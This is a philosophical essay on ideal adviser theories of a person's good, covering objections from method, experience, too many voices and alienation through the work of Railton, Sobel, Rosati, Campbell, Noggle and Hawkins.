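The American philosopher David Lewis published his own theory in a 1989 symposium paper, *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted as Lewis, 1999). He counts something of the right kind as a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions. The theory therefore depends on what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Lewis takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, which resembles the second-order want that Railton attributes to A+. His ideal conditions require the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that a human being can have. This is demanding, but an ordinary person can at least approach it, unlike the unlimited powers of A+.

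Railton defines what is good for A, whereas Lewis, by using "we", defines what is a value for people who share certain dispositions. He allows that people with other dispositions might have other values. He calls his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", a phrase quoted in *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021). Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different, but he admits that it comes uncomfortably close.

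Lewis also builds a connection with motivation into the concept of value. In his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith lists Railton among the philosophers who deny that moral judgment is necessarily connected with motivation. They think people usually want to do what they believe is right because their upbringing taught them to.

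Railton takes an intermediate position on a person's own good. If people became vividly convinced that full reflection would not support one of their desires, they would presumably feel this as a reason against acting on it. Reason and logic need not require this response. Railton calls it a psychological phenomenon of the kind that naturalistic theories of value take as basic.

### An objection from 2025

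Clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means to health. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) asks how Railton's theory deals with things that are good for a person in themselves. In Zhuang's example, David, like Lonnie, is miserable in a foreign country. He wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Listening to music is good in itself for David, though not for everyone. How could anyone tell that his idealized self would want him to go to the festival?

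Zhuang argues that every available answer damages the theory. If only the idealized David can tell, the theory rests on a personal desire that it has not explained. What is good for David is then just what David thinks is good for him, which is circular. If we can tell because David is already a music fan, the festival's value depends on his present state of mind, but Railton requires it to be independent. This answer also fails for people who have never heard music but would love it. The remaining answer is that David would become a fan if fully informed. But the actual David may feel nothing for music, and then his idealized self's enthusiasm gives him no reason to go.

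Railton's text contains replies to most of this. He requires value to be independent of what people believe about it and of whether they have good reason to believe it, so our ignorance of David's interests does not count against their existence. Likewise, the chance of radioactive decay was the same before anyone could calculate it. The theory is also based on what the idealized David wants, not on what he or the actual David thinks is good.

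Independence does not exclude facts about minds either. Railton says the value in question exists only because human beings do, and that a person's past choices help shape their objective interests, just as they do their weight and income. David's capacity to respond to music can be a fact about him even if he has never heard any.

The idealized enthusiast has to advise the David who would actually be standing in the crowd. The facts behind Lonnie's interest include his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and the same must be true for David. If David would be bored all evening, his idealized self would presumably not want him to go.

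The replies are weaker if David would love the festival once there but does not care when he hears that his informed self recommends it. Railton can say only that most people would give such news some weight.

Zhuang's argument about method is stronger. Railton defines what would make a judgment about David's good correct, but the definition provides no way of reaching one. Zhuang thinks this is true of Lonnie as well. We feel sure what Lonnie-Plus would say because we already know that nearly everyone wants to be healthy, but we credit the theory with that knowledge. A program could pass the Lonnie test in the same way, given only the fact that Lonnie was dehydrated. To pass the David test, it would need facts about David himself, perhaps including how he would respond to something he has never heard.

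Zhuang concludes only that the current version of the theory fails, and allows that someone may yet find a method, described in natural terms, for working out what the idealized self would want. David already has a crude method, since he can walk to the festival, listen for half an hour and leave if he dislikes it. The monk can't try forty years as a gardener and then go back and try forty years in the monastery to compare them.

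## The objection from experience: can one judge compare very different lives?

Since the monk can't live both lives, somebody would have to tell him about them, and what he ended up wanting might depend on how they informed him. The philosopher J. David Velleman (1988) raised this objection to Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. People can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want.

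Brandt gives the example of a Harvard professor weighing a job offer from Los Angeles. He recommends that the professor ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy, with the relevant facts vividly in mind. Suppose one of those facts is a fifty-minute drive to work. The professor could read the figure in a table or watch a film of the drive. Both would be accurate, but the film might put him off the job when the table did not. Requiring vividness doesn't settle how to present the facts, because an equally vivid film of the beach might make the job more appealing. Anyone who types the facts of a gardener's life into a program that simulates the monk faces the same choice about how to present them.

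In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) quotes a related argument of Velleman's. No actual person can know everything, so the professor's mind would have to change a great deal before he could. Many different changes would make this possible, and they could leave him with different desires. There may then be no single answer to what he would want if he knew everything. A theorist could pick one change, but the choice might be arbitrary or made for the sake of the result. Railton's "big if", about whether the order in which A+ learns things affects what A+ wants, is one instance of this problem.

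### Sobel's argument

A theorist might answer Velleman by favouring whichever representation gives the truest impression of what a life would be like. Living the life seems likely to give a truer impression than any film. But Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the full-information approach is "unworkable", and a large part of his case is that no adviser could live all the relevant lives and still be fit to judge them. That part runs roughly as follows:

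1. An adviser's preferences settle what is good for a person only if the adviser accurately appreciates every life that the person could lead.
2. Nobody can accurately appreciate certain lives without having lived them.
3. Living one of these lives can leave someone unable to experience another as they would otherwise have experienced it.
4. So the adviser must either live the lives in series, remembering the earlier ones, or live each with amnesia about the others and then remember them all.
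5. An adviser who lives them in series does not experience the later lives accurately.
6. An adviser who lives them with amnesia may be unable to judge them when the memories return, and may go mad.
7. So we have no adviser who meets the condition in step 1.

The second step doesn't apply to every choice. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, remarks that his desire to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. He could learn that from a newspaper, but if Sobel is right, he couldn't learn that way what it would be like to have had a lifeguard's days, friends and ambitions for thirty years. The philosopher L. A. Paul later built a theory of transformative experience on a similar idea.

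For the third step, Sobel recalled in 2009 the example of all the first kisses a person might have. Someone who has already had many kisses can't experience another as they would have if they had never kissed anyone, so an adviser that tries several of these kisses will experience only one of them as a first kiss.

An adviser who lives the possible lives one after another would constantly face this problem. Campbell imagines a person who lives through 1963 in every possible life, and President Kennedy is assassinated in some of them. The news would shock the adviser the first time. In later lives the adviser would already know about it, but the actual person would be hearing it for the first time in any of those lives. Reliving a life to check an earlier impression wouldn't help either, because, as Loeb objects, the number of repetitions affects people's reactions, and they may become bored,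 bitter or indifferent.

Amnesia looks more promising, and Sobel treats it as the adviser's best chance of comparing the lives. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next as though it were the first, and gets all the memories back at the end. The first kiss in each life therefore still feels like a first kiss. Campbell compares this to having a dream that seems real and remembering it vividly on waking.

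Sobel worries that suddenly recalling a life from one evaluative perspective may be very unlike living it from another, so that the adviser can no longer judge it properly. Suppose the monk's adviser lives forty years in the monastery, then forgets them and lives another forty as a gardener with a wife and children. When his memories of the monastery return, he recalls its long silences as a man who has also brought up a family. They may seem empty to him now, although they seemed full while he was living them.

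Campbell stipulates that the adviser's memory preserves how each moment felt at the time, whatever the person came to think of it later, which helps with distortion. But the adviser could remember perfectly that the silence had felt full and still not know how much that should count compared with a child's first steps, a question the monk and the gardener would have answered differently.

Sobel also suggests that the whole process might drive the adviser mad. Stipulating a sane adviser may not solve this problem because, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out, the adviser has to resemble the actual person closely enough to set the standard for that person's good. If anyone that similar to a human being would go mad, no sane adviser could meet this requirement. But nobody has any evidence about how a person would react to regaining the memories of a thousand lifetimes, so this objection carries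 little weight by itself. The worry about recall doesn't depend on the adviser going mad.

Sobel has a better reason for doubting that a tougher mind would solve the problem. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes his remark that the limitations that theorists idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". People have one youth and time for perhaps two careers, and this affects how much they care about each. A being with ten thousand marriages behind it might not see why anyone would struggle to save one. (Sobel's further worry, that such a being might think its actual counterpart better off dead, concerns its sympathies more than its ability to compare.)

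### Too many voices

An adviser is also an informed version of somebody at a particular time. Campbell asks whether we should idealize Susan as she was at five, as she was at twenty or as she is now, at fifty. Choosing Susan at the end of her life, when she will have had the most experience, would still leave us with many possible advisers, because her life could end in many ways and each would give us a different one. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. What people value changes over their lives, and the informed versions of a person at different times may still disagree after each has learned everything.

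Another of Campbell's cases shows how this could happen. Jackie thinks her marriage a great success, unaware that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and judges that woman's life pitiable. That afternoon she finds her husband and sister together and learns the truth. She may now decide that her own life is not pitiable, because it contains friendships and projects that she had undervalued. Both women were deceived, and Jackie knew this each time she judged, yet her verdicts differ. Perhaps she was cold towards the woman in the film or is now protecting herself.

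Sometimes a choice determines which preferences a person will have. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that if they marry they will prefer being unmarried, and that if they stay unmarried they will prefer being married. It is probably more common for people to come to prefer the life they chose.

Suppose someone could lead either life X or life Y, and in each life an informed version of that person scores both lives.

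| | Life X | Life Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scored from inside X | 8 | 4 |
| Scored from inside Y | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6 |

Averaging favours Y. But the size of the units on each scale is arbitrary, just as we can measure a room in feet or inches. If we double both scores given from inside X, they become 16 for X and 8 for Y, which still express the same preference. Averaging now favours X, with (16 + 3) / 2 = 9.5 against (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for Y.

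The self inside X prefers X by 4 points, and the self inside Y prefers Y by 5. If we multiply the first self's scores by some number *k*, X wins whenever *k* is greater than 1.25. The result depends on how many of one self's points equal one of the other's, and we can't work out that exchange rate from either self's preferences. Economists have long had this difficulty in comparing benefits to different people. Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) cites Allan Gibbard's defence of a nineteenth-century view, which Sidgwick shared, that the difficulty arises just as much within a single person.

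A theorist might try to set the exchange rate by stretching each scale to run from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best. With only X and Y, each self gives 1 to its own life and 0 to the other, so the lives tie. We could then add a third life, Z, that scores 5 from inside X and −2 from inside Y on the original scales. The stretched scores from inside X are 1 for X, 0.25 for Z and 0 for Y. From inside Y they are 1 for Y, 0.5 for X and 0 for Z. X now averages 0.75 and Y only 0.5. So whether X is better than Y for this person would depend on whether we included a third life that neither self would choose.

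Muehlhauser and crazy88 think the other replies to the objection also have problems. Picking one self, such as the informed self on a particular day, looks arbitrary. The claim that all of a person's informed selves would agree is substantial and needs a defence. They suggest a parliament of simulated selves that vote and trade. This would produce a decision, but they concede that it may not be an adequate account of what value is.

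### An adviser with no character left

We could ask for one adviser who takes in all of a person's possible lives at once, instead of combining many advisers. Rosati calls this ideal a "birds-eye point of view", which would include every point of view the person would have in leading those lives. She argues that people might not care what someone with that point of view wanted for them, and that the idea of such a person is incoherent.

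Norlin's (1995) review of her paper reconstructs the charge of incoherence by contrasting a choice between whole lives with a choice between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream leaves people with the same tastes they would have had after eating peach, but a choice between living with close sympathy for other people and living in stubborn insensitivity to them decides which of the chooser's sensibilities will grow and which will wither. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character very readily, and would have no settled personality from which to prefer one life to the other.

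Norlin doubts that Rosati proves such an adviser impossible. He thinks she shows only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. A good novelist can write both a saint and a bully convincingly and remain a recognisable person, which suggests that understanding someone else's character does not always mean losing one's own. But writing a bully well requires much less than the full appreciation Rosati has in mind.

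Campbell replies that the adviser does have a perspective, since all those lives are its own experiences, and it can compare them as we compare ours. He also considers an adviser who starts out obtuse and becomes obtuse again after each life, and so can't appreciate what it remembers of the sympathetic life. He thinks that experiencing so many perspectives would make this adviser less obtuse. He may be right, but that would support Rosati's objection. If the experience makes every adviser more sympathetic, the final judge is no longer neutral between the two lives, and the obtuse person can fairly ask why this judge should decide what is good for them.

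### Which step to give up

In 2009, Sobel still thought that informed-desire accounts, the kind of theory he had attacked, were the most plausible available, though he admitted that they faced serious unanswered criticisms. Their defenders can dispute his argument at several points.

In a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa denies that anyone has to live a life to judge it. He thinks an adviser could judge a life from propositional knowledge (knowledge that can be stated as facts), and he doubts that knowing what something is like adds much to an evaluation. We rely on propositional knowledge all the time. Nobody needs to spend ten years in solitary confinement to know that they should avoid it. Likewise, someone who has never tried pineapple could know that they would love it without knowing how it tastes.

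Tupa's reply works best when the facts all favor one life. The monk's adviser could know that he would be content in the monastery and, after a hard first year, content in the garden. It could know exactly what he would say about each life while living it. To turn these facts into a preference, the adviser must still decide how to weigh what he would say as a monk against what he would say as a gardener. This is the missing exchange rate again, and living both lives would not supply it either. Tupa may well be right that the adviser doesn't need experience, but the adviser may still be unable to choose.

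A theorist can instead require less than full information. Murphy prefers to base well-being on people's actual desires, but he observes that Sobel and Rosati argue against theories that require full information, and that a theory requiring less might escape their arguments. Norlin says the same of Rosati's argument. If "full information" meant only what a person is capable of knowing, nobody would have to combine incompatible lives, and he thinks Rosati might accept that account. Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

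This seems the most practical of the replies, but Loeb objects that a limit like Brandt's, to the science of the day, makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. On such a theory, smoking might have been good for a person in 1900 and bad for them in 1970, even though its effect on their lungs was the same. A limit based on what a person is capable of knowing avoids this problem but creates a similar one, because the person's good then depends on their abilities. The monk may be unable to grasp a gardener's life from inside the monastery. If we count only what he can grasp there, his adviser may tell him to stay because of the same ignorance the adviser was meant to correct.

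Loeb also objects that learning enough about one's possible lives could take many lifetimes. Defenders of the theory can answer that he and Sobel are attributing human weaknesses to a being that by definition lacks them. Loeb replies by appealing to the laws of human psychology. A mind that never tires or gets bored seems compatible with physics, so such a being is probably possible, but it is much less clear that it would be a version of Loeb.

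### Campbell's ranking

Campbell keeps the requirement that the adviser live every life and argues that the comparison is easier than it looks. His adviser lives the lives with amnesia, as many times as necessary, and compares them in pairs. A life gets two points each time it wins, one when the adviser can't tell which is better, and none when it loses.

Campbell's point system deals with a familiar difficulty about close comparisons. The adviser may be unable to tell which of X and Y is better, or which of Y and Z, and still be sure that X is better than Z. X gets three points, Y two and Z one, which puts them in a sensible order. Campbell claims only that such a ranking should be accurate, not perfectly precise.

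If the adviser is equally good at telling any two lives apart, the system never ranks a worse life above a better one. It can rank lives wrongly when one is so unlike the others that the adviser can't compare it with them. Suppose life in the monastery is the best of four lives, but the adviser returns a tie each time it compares that life with another. With two points for a win and one for a tie, the monastery gets three points. Another life that ties with it and beats the remaining two gets five, and comes first.

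Campbell would deny that this could happen, because he thinks people find two experiences hard to compare only when they are close in value. If someone claims that a good Thai meal and an hour of playing catch with their son can't be compared, he imagines adding a hair in the food, then a huffy waiter, then too much spice. Eventually the game of catch is clearly better, so he concludes that both belong on one scale. But if the meal and the game had been nearly equal, the hair alone should have settled the comparison. If the person remains unsure until the third or fourth mishap, closeness doesn't seem to explain the difficulty.

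Campbell's adviser also judges something narrower than a person's good, namely how satisfying each life feels from the inside. Campbell thinks this task is so simple that a lab rat might manage it by pressing levers. He expects everyone who had the same experiences to give the same verdict, just as anyone who had one woman's exact experiences of tasting thirty-one ice creams would agree about which she enjoyed most. This removes the problem of too many voices, and the judge no longer needs much of a character.

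But Campbell deliberately doesn't ask what the ideal adviser would want for the actual person, which is the question the adviser was supposed to answer. He allows that someone's most satisfying life might be a serial killer's, and hopes that most people's advisers would not want such a life for them. On his account, Jackie's life before she learned of the affair was also exactly as good as it felt. He admits that if there is no fact about how satisfying lives are, the problem of too many voices returns, and he knows of no adequate solution.

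### Lives that nobody can rank

The remaining option is to accept that some lives are not comparable. We could say that life X is better than life Y for a person only if every suitably informed version of that person prefers X. When they disagree, neither life is better, and the two are not exactly equal. Firth's analysis of right and wrong similarly requires every ideal observer to approve.

This rule uses only the order in which each self ranks the lives, so doubling one self's scores changes nothing. In the worked example, it doesn't determine whether X or Y is better, but it can still rule out other lives. If a life W scored 3 from inside X and 2 from inside Y, both selves would rank W below both X and Y, so the person would have reason to avoid W.

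The theory is still defensible on these terms, but it may help least with choices like the monk's, because the lives that change people most are the ones whose informed selves are most likely to disagree. As with Firth's observers, the definition doesn't settle how often they would disagree.

A program that simulated several informed versions of the monk could follow the same rule. It could restart each version without memories of the others, so no version would have to recover from amnesia. If every version preferred the garden, the program could report that. If they disagreed, it could report the disagreement and what each version cared about. A single score out of ten for each life would hide both the disagreement and how the program's designers had chosen to weigh the versions' concerns against each other.

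## The objection from alienation: why should my idealized self's wishes count for me?

Suppose every informed version of the monk did prefer the garden. The monk could believe this and still ask what it has to do with him. The philosopher Mark Johnston raised this question in the 1989 symposium on dispositional theories of value. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* quotes a passage in which Johnston imagines learning that an ideal judge values things differently from him and answering "So what?" Johnston thinks a person can give this answer without despising reason or value.

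If the answer is fair, it undermines the main attraction of ideal adviser theories, which is that they take the standard for a person's good from that person.

### A demand that first supports the theory

Railton himself makes the demand behind the monk's question. In *Facts and values*, first published in 1986, Railton (2003) argued that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with something the person would find compelling or attractive to some degree, "at least if he were rational and aware". A view on which it might fail to engage them in any such way would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

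Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates alienation with Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and religion are good for many people, but claiming that Ann's are good in themselves for her would seem to ignore what they are like for her.

The simplest desire theory easily meets Railton's demand, but it also counts desires that rest on ignorance. Loeb gives the example of wanting to see a man hanged and losing the desire on learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The new attitude seems better, and the information seems to have improved it. A full-information account combines this thought with Railton's demand by tying a person's good to what would move them if they knew the facts. Railton's clause about being rational and aware allows this, since it lets something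 be good for people who feel nothing for it now, as pineapple can be good for someone who has never wanted any.

Philosophers disagree about how much the demand requires. Fanciullo discusses a strong version from Dale Dorsey, on which something is good for people only if they value it. Babies and cats probably can't value anything in this sense, yet a baby's health is surely good for it. Some philosophers sympathetic to the strong version, including Benjamin Yelle, hold that adults and infants need different theories of well-being. Fanciullo thinks it more plausible to weaken the demand, so that a person needs only some positive feeling in connection with the thing, such as a baby's enjoyment of its milk.

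An ideal adviser theory has its own difficulty with babies, because a fully informed baby would hardly be a baby at all. Adults raise the same difficulty to a lesser degree. If becoming fully informed changes what people find attractive, the adviser's recommendation may engage only the adviser, and the actual person may feel as little for it as Ann feels for her job. Railton's theory would then fail his own demand that a person's good must engage that person.

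### How information can change what the adviser cares about

Noggle shows how a theorist who sets out to correct mistaken desires ends up altering a person's character. Dave is lonely and would love having a cat but has never thought of getting one. Learning a single fact would correct his desires. Someone else correctly believes, on the word of friends, that opera would enrich their life, but won't want to go until they have heard some, and perhaps not until they have had some musical education. A third person is too impatient to appreciate being a parent, but would find it immensely rewarding if they became more patient.

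In each case the person seems to be missing something good, so the theorist is under pressure to correct all three. But a theorist who makes people more patient has to say which other traits to give them. Noggle remarks that if he became more spiritual he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly he might leave philosophy for a business degree. Calling either trait correct would assume an answer to what makes a life go well.

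Rosati's first argument against full-information accounts, as Norlin reports it, concerns empathy. Her example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and failures and doesn't empathize with them. The woman's adviser must fully understand what it is like to go on living this way, including the discomfort she causes. Rosati holds that the adviser can't understand this discomfort without empathizing with the friends. An adviser who empathizes with them will mind their discomfort, and may therefore want the woman to keep quiet. The woman doesn't mind it, so she may have no reason to care that her adviser does. Rosati compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no need to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants them to.

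The comparison with pie is unfair to Railton, because his A+ advises A as A actually is. Lonnie-Plus took into account how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, and an adviser who knew that its counterpart hated chocolate would recommend something else. The tactless woman's case is harder. Her adviser also knows that she is indifferent, but it still cares about her friends. It might even recommend that she become more empathetic, although her lack of empathy is what keeps the advice from moving her.

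The most doubtful part of the argument is the move from understanding a feeling to caring about it. A skilled con man may know exactly how humiliated his victim will feel, and use that knowledge. An adviser who understood the friends in this way could be well informed without acquiring any new concern for them. Rosati can answer that the theory requires full imaginative appreciation, and that few people could feel someone else's embarrassment so vividly and remain unmoved. This is plausible, but it is a claim about human psychology and doesn't follow from the idea of full information. Norlin likewise says that whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted for them is an empirical question, and he leaves it open.

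The woman also has other concerns. If she likes having company at weekends, her adviser could want her to be more tactful so that she doesn't lose her friends, and she would understand that reason. The objection applies fully only when nothing the adviser could mention would matter to her.

### Identity, concern and authority

The monk might doubt that an adviser who knows all about gardening is the same person as he is, that it cares about what he cares about, or that he has any reason to accept its advice. A theorist who tells him to listen because the adviser is him addresses only the first doubt.

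The adviser is numerically identical to the monk if they are the same individual, as an old man is the same individual as the boy in his school photograph. Noggle observes that events could turn the physical individual he now is into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. Even if the neo-Nazi were numerically the same person as Noggle, his concerns would be radically opposed to Noggle's, and Noggle says he would be disgusted by this future self. Numerical identity therefore does not guarantee shared concerns, and it does not give the neo-Nazi any authority. If Noggle learned that he would one day hold racist views, he would have no reason to adopt them now, and might have a strong reason to avoid anything that would lead him to them.

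Shared concerns and authority don't require numerical identity either. Two friends can care about the same things, and a patient can reasonably accept a doctor's advice.

An adviser who shares a person's concerns may still have no authority for that person. Someone as ignorant as the monk could share all his concerns and know nothing he doesn't. But a callous person who wants to be kinder may welcome advice from someone whose sympathies they don't yet have.

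Murphy compares Rosati's worry about authority to a question about Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asks which principles people would agree to in an imaginary situation, and critics such as Ronald Dworkin have asked why an agreement between imaginary people should bind real ones. A defender of ideal advisers could reply that advice, unlike a contract, doesn't need to bind anyone, and that we listen to advisers such as doctors because they know things we don't.

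This reply works best if the adviser's verdict only tracks what is good for a person, as a doctor's verdict tracks facts that hold whatever the doctor thinks. If the verdict is what makes something good for the person, the adviser still knows more than the person about gardens and monasteries, but there is no fact independent of the verdict about which life is better, so the adviser cannot be an expert on that. The theorist must then explain why the adviser's preference, rather than the person's own, should make something good for that person. Shared concern would explain this well, but numerical identity alone would not.

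### Rosati's test for a person's good

Someone who is drunk or in a rage may dismiss excellent advice, so Rosati counts a "So what?" against a theory only when it comes from a person in "ordinary optimal conditions", who is calm and has the available information. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains that most people are in these conditions most of the time. The conditions exclude being asleep, delusional or clinically depressed, but they don't require unusual knowledge.

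Rosati developed the test in 1996 under the name "two-tier internalism". It sets two requirements for an option to be good for someone. First, if the person were in whatever conditions would make their judgment fully authoritative, and were about to take their actual self's place, they would want their actual self to choose the option. Second, the actual person, in ordinary optimal conditions, would care about what they would want under those authoritative conditions.

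Lonnie probably passes. He has no desire for clear fluids, but if he is sober and reasonably calm, he cares what he would want if he knew what was wrong with him. If he learned that he would want fluids, he would be somewhat motivated to drink them. The tactless woman may fail, because she may not care what a more empathetic version of herself would want. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, so even if a person would defer to their informed self about everything, some of what it wants may not be good for them.

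Hawkins objects that it is very hard to tell whether any particular person meets these conditions. She also thinks that the test fails to distinguish goods that people already have from goods they could have.

Hawkins holds that something a person already has is good in itself for them only if they meet a condition. If they are aware of it, they must respond positively to it at the time or have a lasting positive attitude towards it. If they are unaware of it, it must be true that they would have responded positively had they been aware. Samia, for example, is a newspaper writer who takes no pleasure in writing, is not made happy by it and sees no value in it. Hawkins can't imagine any fact about an idealized Samia that would show that writing is good in itself for Samia now. Hawkins also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that if someone is too depressed to respond to their family's love,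 the love isn't good in itself for them at that time. The family still has strong reasons to give it, and getting treatment is still a good choice.

For goods that people could have in the future, Hawkins drops the demand for motivation altogether. Her example, borrowed from Guy Fletcher, is Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. If pleasure makes lives go well, Maud's best choice may be to start changing her beliefs, but knowing how much pleasure she would gain gives her no motivation to do so. Hawkins also describes Martha, an artist whose bouts of depression improve her work, in a case that doesn't depend on that view of well-being. A drug would end the depression and let Martha have healthy relationships and succeed at other things, but it would slightly alter her personality and make her art much worse. Hawkins supposes that life with the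 drug would be the best one open to her. Martha might still not want that life, even if she knew everything about it and wasn't depressed at the time.

Rosati could reply that Maud may still care, in a general way, what an informed Maud would want. She probably does, but she is also sure that an informed Maud would shun pleasure. As Noggle explains in a footnote, people expect an ideal judge to share their beliefs and values. If someone told Maud that her informed self recommended pleasure, she would be more likely to reject the report than to change her life. The advice could therefore pass Rosati's test without having any practical effect.

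On Hawkins's account, gardening can be good for the monk even if he doesn't care about it now, provided he would respond positively to it once he was a gardener. This seems right for Lonnie and the pineapple, and it means the monk doesn't need to accept his adviser's authority. But the account excludes very little if a person can be changed drastically. A drug that made the monk adore counting grass would also make him respond positively to his life. Hawkins offers only a necessary condition, so she isn't committed to calling that life good for him, but some other part of a theory would have to explain why it isn't.

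### An adviser who thinks the person better off dead

In 1994, Sobel added that an adviser used to perfection might judge the actual person's life not worth living. Many people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and a being that never forgets or misunderstands anything might see an ordinary human life in much the same way. The theory would then imply that death is best for the monk, even though he is content.

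Defenders can reply that the adviser's task is to say what it wants for the monk in his situation, knowing how his days feel to him, so it doesn't matter whether the adviser would enjoy being a monk after being nearly perfect. Yudkowsky's comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a procedure for correcting a model of a person that could supply this knowledge. The corrected model could keep a copy of the uncorrected one and use it to predict that the monk would be delighted by a fine morning that the adviser itself would find dull.

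A small calculation shows one mistake that the reply corrects. Suppose a life no better than no life at all is worth 0, the monk's life is worth 20, and the adviser's own condition is worth 100. From the adviser's position, the monk's life is a loss of 80. If the adviser compares that loss with the 0 it assigns to death, death looks better, but only because the two are measured from different starting points. From the adviser's position, death is a loss of 100, so the monk's life is still better by 20. People tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, but doubling both losses doesn't change which is larger.

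The reply therefore covers an adviser that misjudges the monk's experience or measures it from the wrong baseline, but not one that has come to value other things. An adviser could know exactly how peaceful the monk's mornings are and still think that peace is worthless without understanding. It would then score his life below 0 without making any factual or arithmetical error. As Railton acknowledges, A+ may also be unable to set aside desires that came with his improved condition. In that case, the verdict "better off dead" is an extreme example of Rosati's problem, in which an adviser no longer shares the concerns of the person it advises.

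### Which concerns should survive

A theorist could require some of the person's concerns to survive the idealization, but would have to say which ones. The obvious choice is everything that motivates the person now. Rosati objects that full-information accounts then cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be, because people hold ideals that conflict with their present motives. A timid person, for example, may admire courage but rarely act on that admiration.

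Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are part of what motivates someone. If so, the timid person's adviser can recommend becoming braver and appeal to something the timid person already cares about. Beaulieu also argues that full information changes someone's motives for the better, so the changes don't deprive the informed self's judgments of authority.

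The point about ideals works for the callous person who wishes to be kinder, but it doesn't help with the tactless woman unless she has an ideal of kindness. In her case, the argument depends on the claim about beneficial changes, which needs a standard of benefit. If the standard is what the informed self approves of, the claim assumes the authority that Rosati questions. If it is something else, that standard itself seems to function as a theory of well-being.

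Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, offers an account of what ideals do that helps to explain why advice appeals to people and why they resist it. Her examples are commitments such as being a good enough daughter or friend. A woman committed to being a good enough daughter sees her mother's illness as a reason to help. Her ideal is part of the viewpoint from which the illness looks like a reason, and she doesn't usually reason from the fact that she has the ideal.

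An adviser with different ideals may therefore count some facts as reasons when the person does not. The tactless woman can learn that her friends go quiet when she speaks, but she won't see this as a reason to stop. She could still obey her adviser, but she would then resemble what Buss and others call a "normative fetishist", someone who aims to do whatever they have reason to do and finds nothing in their circumstances important in itself. Buss compares such a person to someone who follows an order without understanding why it makes sense. Rosati's test permits this kind of connection, since it requires only that people care about what their informed selves would want. That is better than complete indifference, but it may still be a fairly alienated way to relate to one's own good.

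Buss also thinks that holding an ideal involves assuming that it is really a good way to be. This gives people a reason to listen to a better-informed self, because they can recognise that their ideals might be mistaken. They would also use their present ideals to judge whether any correction was an improvement.

Noggle tries to separate what an adviser may correct from what it must leave alone. He pictures a person's beliefs and desires as a web. The convictions, values and projects around which the person has built the rest are at the centre, and passing moods, whims and ordinary perceptual beliefs are at the edges. A change preserves someone's integrity, in his sense, if it keeps the central attitudes that make them who they are psychologically. He would correct the edges and leave the centre largely intact. Dave's informed self may therefore want a cat, because a cat serves Dave's existing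 desire for companionship.

This gives Dave a direct answer if he asks "So what?" The advice serves what he most cares about, and he didn't know how to get it. Noggle argues that theorists lost sight of this because they treated correcting desires like correcting beliefs. A theory can safely remove everything personal from an ideal believer's standpoint, because what is true is true for everyone. But what is good for Dave may not be good for anyone else, so a theory of his good can't remove what is particular to him.

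Noggle's proposal is the most convincing of these replies for everyday advice, but it has less to offer when the centre of the web is in question. Rosati put to him the case of a man, whom Noggle calls Randy, who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's defence of selfishness. Randy wants to be less isolated and is puzzled that people find him rude. Noggle says that Randy may hold two incompatible core values and must ask which to keep. Randy can use his other core values to decide. This is like choosing whether to play chess or draughts, whereas ordinary questions about well-being are like choosing a move in a game already under way. Noggle admits that the web has no sharp boundary between centre and edge, so questions about what would benefit someone shade into questions about what sort of person to become.

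The monk has lived by his vocation since early childhood, so it is probably at the centre of his web. Noggle's theory protects it for that reason, even though the monk never had a chance to compare it with anything else. If leaving would mean giving up the vocation, Noggle would treat the choice as largely about what kind of person to be, and would look to moral and other ideals as well as well-being to settle it. Hawkins could say more simply that leaving would be good for the monk if life outside would contain more that is good for him while he lives it.

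If the monk left and spent thirty happy years in the garden, most people would say that leaving had been good for him, which supports Hawkins's view. Noggle can agree, but only by judging from the point of view the man has after becoming a gardener. If the monk had stayed, he could have said just as fairly that staying was good for him.

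## Why idealize, and in which way? The debate from 2005 to 2021

A theorist who wants to consult an informed version of the monk needs a reason for changing him first, and the philosopher David Enoch thought that most such theorists had none. In *Why idealize?* (2005), he compares a person's desires to a watch. People who want to know the time have reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because this brings the reading closer to the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading instead determined the time, the watch could never be wrong, and cleaning it would be pointless.

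Enoch concludes that subjective theories face a dilemma. If they use the desires people actually have, they give results he thinks nobody could accept. If they correct the desires first, the results improve, but the only good reason for the correction seems to be that desires track a good that exists independently of them. A theorist who accepts that reason has given up the claim that desires make things good.

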